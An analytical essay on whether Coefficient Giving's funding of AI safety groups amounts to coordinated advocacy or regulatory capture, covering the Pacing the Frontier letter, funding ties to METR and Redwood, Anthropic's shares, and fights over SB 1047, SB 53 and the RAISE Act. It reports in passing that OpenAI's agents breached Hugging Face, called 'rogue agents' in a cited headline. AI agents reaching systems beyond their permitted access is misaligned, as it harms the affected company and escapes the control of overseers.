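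Sacks also gets the timing wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes mass publicity as a recent change of strategy, after a decade in which donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. The Future of Life Institute began its programme for online creators in 2025, the year Sacks made his accusation, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. Both efforts aim to change public opinion, but neither is a Coefficient project, and both began too late to account for most of the distrust Sacks described.

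Public fears about AI are harder to summarise than they were a year ago. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. But in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These findings are compatible, since people can tell a pollster they worry about extinction and still care more about their jobs. The poll nonetheless weakens the old defence that hardly anyone outside the movement thinks about extinction.

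Other donors fund criticism of AI on different grounds. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition that wants to end a few companies' control over decisions about AI.

### The letter and the resignation

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first count of signatures, and two days later Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number above 1,200. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief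 scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post spread much further after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, argued in October that effective altruists had planned all this. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, starts with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the two companies disclosed on 21 July. Two congressmen introduced AI bills within two days, and the letter appeared five days after that. Wang notes that both congressmen had taken donations from Anthropic, and that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support.

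Somebody clearly organised the letter, and probably began before the breach, since a week is a short time in which to recruit over a thousand employees of rival companies. The letter's organisers also disclosed the two nonprofits' help. Whether Coefficient was behind any of it depends on links of very different kinds:

| Person or group | Link | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others | Other donors |
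| Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel | Earlier job at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Biographical |
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | Adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | Coefficient, through another organisation |
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | Former director at Longview Philanthropy; spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 | Biographical |
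| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute | Biographical |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Donation to a political committee that relies mainly on Anthropic's money | Anthropic |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant; helped to analyse the Hugging Face breach | Coefficient |
| Jacob Coxon | Reported scholarship of $20,159 in 2022 | Good Ventures |
| Jacob Coxon | Fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology", in 2021 | Reportedly other effective altruist funds |

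Encode's *Donate* page does not name Coefficient as a funder. It says the group refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies but accepts it from their ordinary employees. The most substantial direct link is the Redwood grant, because it means an organisation Coefficient funds helped establish what happened in an incident that campaigners then used. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also describes the grant. But OpenAI invited Redwood in and had good reason not to want the incident exaggerated.

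The details about Coxon come from *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the doomers' arguments, relies on the Capital Research Center for the claim that Coxon received a scholarship, and admits that the exact sum is "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He argues that Coxon held his views before he trained a large model, and followed the movement's advice to take a job at a leading lab and change it from within. If so, the popular story of an engineer alarmed by his own work is misleading. But a student grant four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone told Coxon when to resign, and Goertzel says he left two months before his shares vested.

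In the clearest joint campaign, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote publicly to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to demand binding safety standards, independent audits of AI models and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed. So did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which have their own reasons to distrust technology companies. This was lobbying, but by a coalition much broader than effective altruism.

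### The backlash on X

The attacks on Coxon and his supporters also looked organised to some people. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation.

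Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-aligned political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House. The White House reposted a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "a HOAX".

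Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data cannot show what share of all criticism came from industry. One would also expect a jump after a post with 173 million views if thousands of people reacted separately. He acknowledges that some heavy posters had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the warnings are hype. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so he is not a neutral observer. Like Wang, he finds people with common interests who posted or published at about the same time, but neither has a message in which one of these people instructs another. Johnston's case is somewhat stronger because several of the accounts he selected belong to organisations that exist to influence AI policy.

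### Disagreement among the grantees

Muehlhauser, who posts online as lukeprog, responded in late 2024 to the charge that his organisation directs its grantees. He wrote that its AI teams spend almost no time advocating particular policies, and instead fund many groups to develop and argue for ideas. He said these groups often disagree and sometimes push for nearly opposite policies. He also said his organisation had funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work, including some who doubt that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

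Some disagreement among the grantees is easy to confirm. EleutherAI, which received a research grant, releases open models, whereas Alstott's plan at RAND was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. A funder that wanted only alarming numbers would not have kept supporting the institute. These examples are better evidence of disagreement about facts and priorities than of grantees opposing each other on the same bill.

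Campaigners outside the grant lists disagree more openly. The plan described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) goes well beyond the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe*, the journalist Robert Wright and the activist Holly Elmore debated whether the letter had asked for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

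The most useful evidence about the funder's power is in the comments under Muehlhauser's post. He had written that work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and that his team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders". A reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available and that the shortage was of good projects.

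Another commenter replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance to fund conservative groups would deter people from starting them. Muehlhauser rejected the figure. Alexander Berger later said that other donors provided about 15% of Open Philanthropy's funds in 2024, which suggests that the figure was too high, although the commenter wanted to exclude grants those donors would have made anyway. Even at 85%, the preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures have a large effect on which groups can exist.

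Those preferences also make conservative allies look suspicious. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First, a right-leaning group that wants limits on AI, a front for the effective altruist left. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed the group's founding document, did not need grants to build their audiences.

The same commenter guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could reduce a group's chance of getting a grant. He offered no example, but if grantees believe it, they may avoid such criticism without being told to. Muehlhauser followed up with a list of times staff and grantees had criticised AI companies. The list is good evidence against the charge that they protect the companies, but it does not show whether they feel free to criticise the donor.

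## Whether the funding serves regulatory capture

A lobby can serve companies without taking instructions from them and without its members wanting to. Marc Andreessen based his June 2023 argument on this possibility, and his argument remains the best account of how sincere donors could end up paying for regulatory capture.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023) borrowed the central idea of *Why AI Will Save the World* from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle pointed out that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays were supported by both Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who wanted a day without legal competition. Andreessen credits the idea only to "economists" and moves the story to Prohibition.

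Andreessen describes the Baptists of AI as people who sincerely expect a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it") and whose warnings create a demand for rules. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if those rules protected a small group of approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger, because the bootleggers are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

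His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", yet the same banks are now much larger. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of that growth came from mergers during the crisis, before the law existed, and the law also led to stricter capital rules for the biggest banks. But the law did burden mid-sized banks. In 2018, after lobbying from those banks, Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

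The only donor Andreessen names is Sam Bankman-Fried, not Open Philanthropy. However, he writes that anyone who receives grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and links there to a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy also supported. This is the weakest part of the essay because a grant, though it may give a researcher a reason to exaggerate, does not give him a product to protect from competitors.

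A month later Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could build AI without "fleets of lawyers". He said their lobbying was aimed at open-source developers as well as start-ups. His firm declined to say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models.

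The regulatory capture theory works only if the rules burden rivals more than incumbents, and if incumbents want them. To implicate Open Philanthropy, critics must also show that its grants helped bring those rules about. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a good candidate for the "bootlegger", who supports a rule because he stands to profit from it. He asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

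### The dispute over open models

Andreessen's argument fits open-weight models best, because a rule against releasing them would hurt developers who give models away and help those who sell access. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asked where the evidence for such a rule came from. The post traced every citation on biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Several of the citations led back to one experiment that had not compared a chatbot with an ordinary internet search, so it could not have shown that open models were harmless.

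1a3orn then traced Open Philanthropy's grants, which included about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the experiment's authors worked, half a million dollars to a think tank called Helena, and $77,000 to the person who wrote another cited paper. Open Philanthropy had also given at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn put the total at "at least tens of millions", but these sums come to about $11 million, and the two largest went to organisations that also do a lot of other work.

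In the post, 1a3orn offers two explanations and allows for a mixture of them. Open Philanthropy may have wanted to know the answer and paid for badly designed studies, or it may have got the citations it wanted to support a ban it already favoured.

Those who replied to the criticism conceded a lot about the science. A researcher who co-wrote a second SecureBio paper agreed that a comparison with Google would have made it more rigorous. He said the team had discussed one and decided against it, but he stood by the claim that more capable open models would increase the danger. Other readers pointed out that the policy paper did not recommend banning existing models. Its authors wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming those models were already too risky, only that developers should assess the risks before each release.

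James Smith made the best reply on funding. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had also funded research which concluded that AI contributes little to this risk and that restricting access to models would not reduce it much. That makes it hard to believe Open Philanthropy was paying for one particular conclusion. His reply does not answer the complaint about quality, because a funder who shares its grantees' worries may be slow to notice that a study lacks a control group.

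One commenter thought it quite possible that the United States would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years. No such ban followed, so if the grants were meant to bring one about, they failed. In August 2025, OpenAI itself released open-weight models.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy has been unusually close to the companies its grantees want to restrain. In 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). In its published explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

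The Amodeis left to found Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Dario is chief executive. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. An earlier profile by the evaluator METR, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

These ties gave the funder access, but they did not always help the companies. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

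Dustin Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. He and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times story quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

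Andreessen's advice about people who fund AI while warning about it was to "watch their actions, not their words". By that test, the transfer counts in the couple's favour, since they gave up billions of dollars, but the refusal to name the nonprofit counts against them because it stops outsiders from checking which grants depend on Anthropic's success.

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced grants, but it went too far in saying that nothing existed to prevent it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, close friends, former employers and financial interests. The legal team can then call for an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and the organisation discourages them from joining grantees' boards. However,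 the public summary deals with employees' private interests, and removing an employee from a grant cannot resolve the conflict created when a foundation itself holds shares in an AI company.

### Anthropic's shares and the evaluators

Kevin Bass's argument starts from those shares, which he says Good Ventures holds. He describes a loop in which Anthropic's rising value pays for both the warnings and the evaluators, and calls it "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". The loop does not require anyone to lie. Dario Amodei has proposed METR as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. Bass argues that METR's funders depend on the shares, so METR cannot risk harming the company.

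His figure of $7.7 billion for the stake is plausible. Anthropic raised money in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, which would make his starting figure of $500 million about 0.8% of the company. Ignoring any new shares issued since, that stake would reach $7.7 billion when Anthropic was worth about $950 billion. The company went public at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), which would make the same stake worth about $12 billion.

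It is less certain that Good Ventures owns the shares, since the couple's spokesman did not name the nonprofit. If it does, Bass's claim that the shares make up most of its portfolio is roughly right. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, before the transfer, so another $7.7 billion would be about half of the new total.

Bass overstates his case when he writes that the groups warning about AI would be crippled or die if Anthropic failed. Good Ventures had nearly $8 billion without Anthropic and could have supported them for years. But at the $2 billion a year that Coefficient expects to give across all its causes in 2026, that money would last only about four years.

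Bass is wrong that METR itself is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier said that it would accept some of those employee donations, up to half its budget, so the rule has become stricter. METR's published list of more than a dozen donors, which is incomplete, includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately moving away from that source.

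Some indirect links remain. METR takes money recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR's published rule covers employees of AI companies but not investors in them. Staff also move between these organisations, as Bass says. METR employs Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist at Redwood Research when it helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

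METR's dependence on AI companies is more worrying. The companies voluntarily let METR test their models and give it large amounts of free computing. A company that dislikes a report can stop doing both, and no donor can prevent that.

Bass's argument works better for organisations that do take Coefficient's money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Redwood reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, which shows how much a research group can depend on a few large grants. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a milder version of his point, arguing that as AI fortunes fund more of the scrutiny of AI, budgets for that work will rise and fall with AI share prices. A crash would leave less money for checking AI systems just when companies were under most pressure to cut corners.

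An evaluator with a conflict of interest can still be tough. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times.

Alexander Berger, who rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation", told Semafor's Ben Smith that Coefficient also works in many of the same areas as the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his senior colleagues. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement, in which the company has lost allies who helped to build it. This weakens the claim that Coefficient's grantees exist to protect Anthropic, since some of them are doing little to protect it.

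### Who backed which laws

The capture theory predicts that big AI companies will support the laws that safety groups want, and that small companies will bear the cost. Four fights since 2024 test it:

| Measure | Main target | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed, September 2024 |
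| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | State legislatures | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Anthropic, Encode | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with a $500 million revenue threshold in the final deal | Encode; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final deal | Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade groups | Signed, December 2025 |

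SB 1047 is the hardest of these for the critics to explain. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so the funder's network was involved. But most of the leading companies fought the bill, which fits Luke Muehlhauser's claim that grantees support policies the big laboratories oppose. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

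The size thresholds also fit poorly with Andreessen's theory. A start-up that spends $5 million training a model has no obligations under any of these laws, and neither does the average university. Newsom made almost the opposite complaint in his veto message, that a law aimed only at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

Critics reasonably answer that many start-ups build on open-weight models that a large company has paid to train. If liability made Meta stop releasing them, those start-ups would suffer even though the law exempted them. A compute threshold can also catch more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year. The objection about open-weight models was strong against SB 1047, which threatened developers with liability for what others did with their models. It is weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires large developers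 to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Anthropic may still gain from SB 53. It had already published a safety plan, so it had to do little to comply, while its competitors had to catch up. This is a real commercial advantage of the kind a bootlegger would want. But the competitors that had to do the extra work were mostly companies such as Google and Meta, not the small rivals Andreessen had in mind. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also complained about an early version of the RAISE Act because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies.

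The two sides differ most clearly over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. Large companies usually prefer one regulator to fifty. A weak national rule that cancelled stricter state laws would suit them, and it would also be regulatory capture. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, Donald Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. The safety groups have consistently opposed preemption, including in their September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders.

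Critics can also point to events in 2026, beginning with Anthropic's donations to the two congressmen behind July's AI bills. Johnston noted in his study of the backlash that by late September Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed developing ways to pace frontier AI. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could preserve their lead, which is close to the cartel Andreessen described. The effect would depend on the terms, since a limit on only the largest developers would give smaller ones time to catch up, while a limit on everyone would keep them behind.

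### Money in elections

Companies' political donations are better evidence of what they want than their statements. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), began in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. It supports a single national framework for AI in place of state laws, and the first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act.

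Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times that amount, according to early figures. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two sides because it sets one group's total income against one company's gift. But the industry side also includes other groups. Meta has funded its own committees, and Innovation Council Action, another industry-aligned group, has ties to the All-In podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts.

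Critics can fairly object to Anthropic's $20 million, since a company that helps elect the people who will regulate it should expect suspicion, whatever it says about safety. But the money came from Anthropic, and Good Ventures, as a private foundation, is not allowed to fund election campaigns. Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with Andreessen's theory. If strict AI laws protected the incumbents, the president of OpenAI would have little reason to spend millions of dollars opposing the people who write them.
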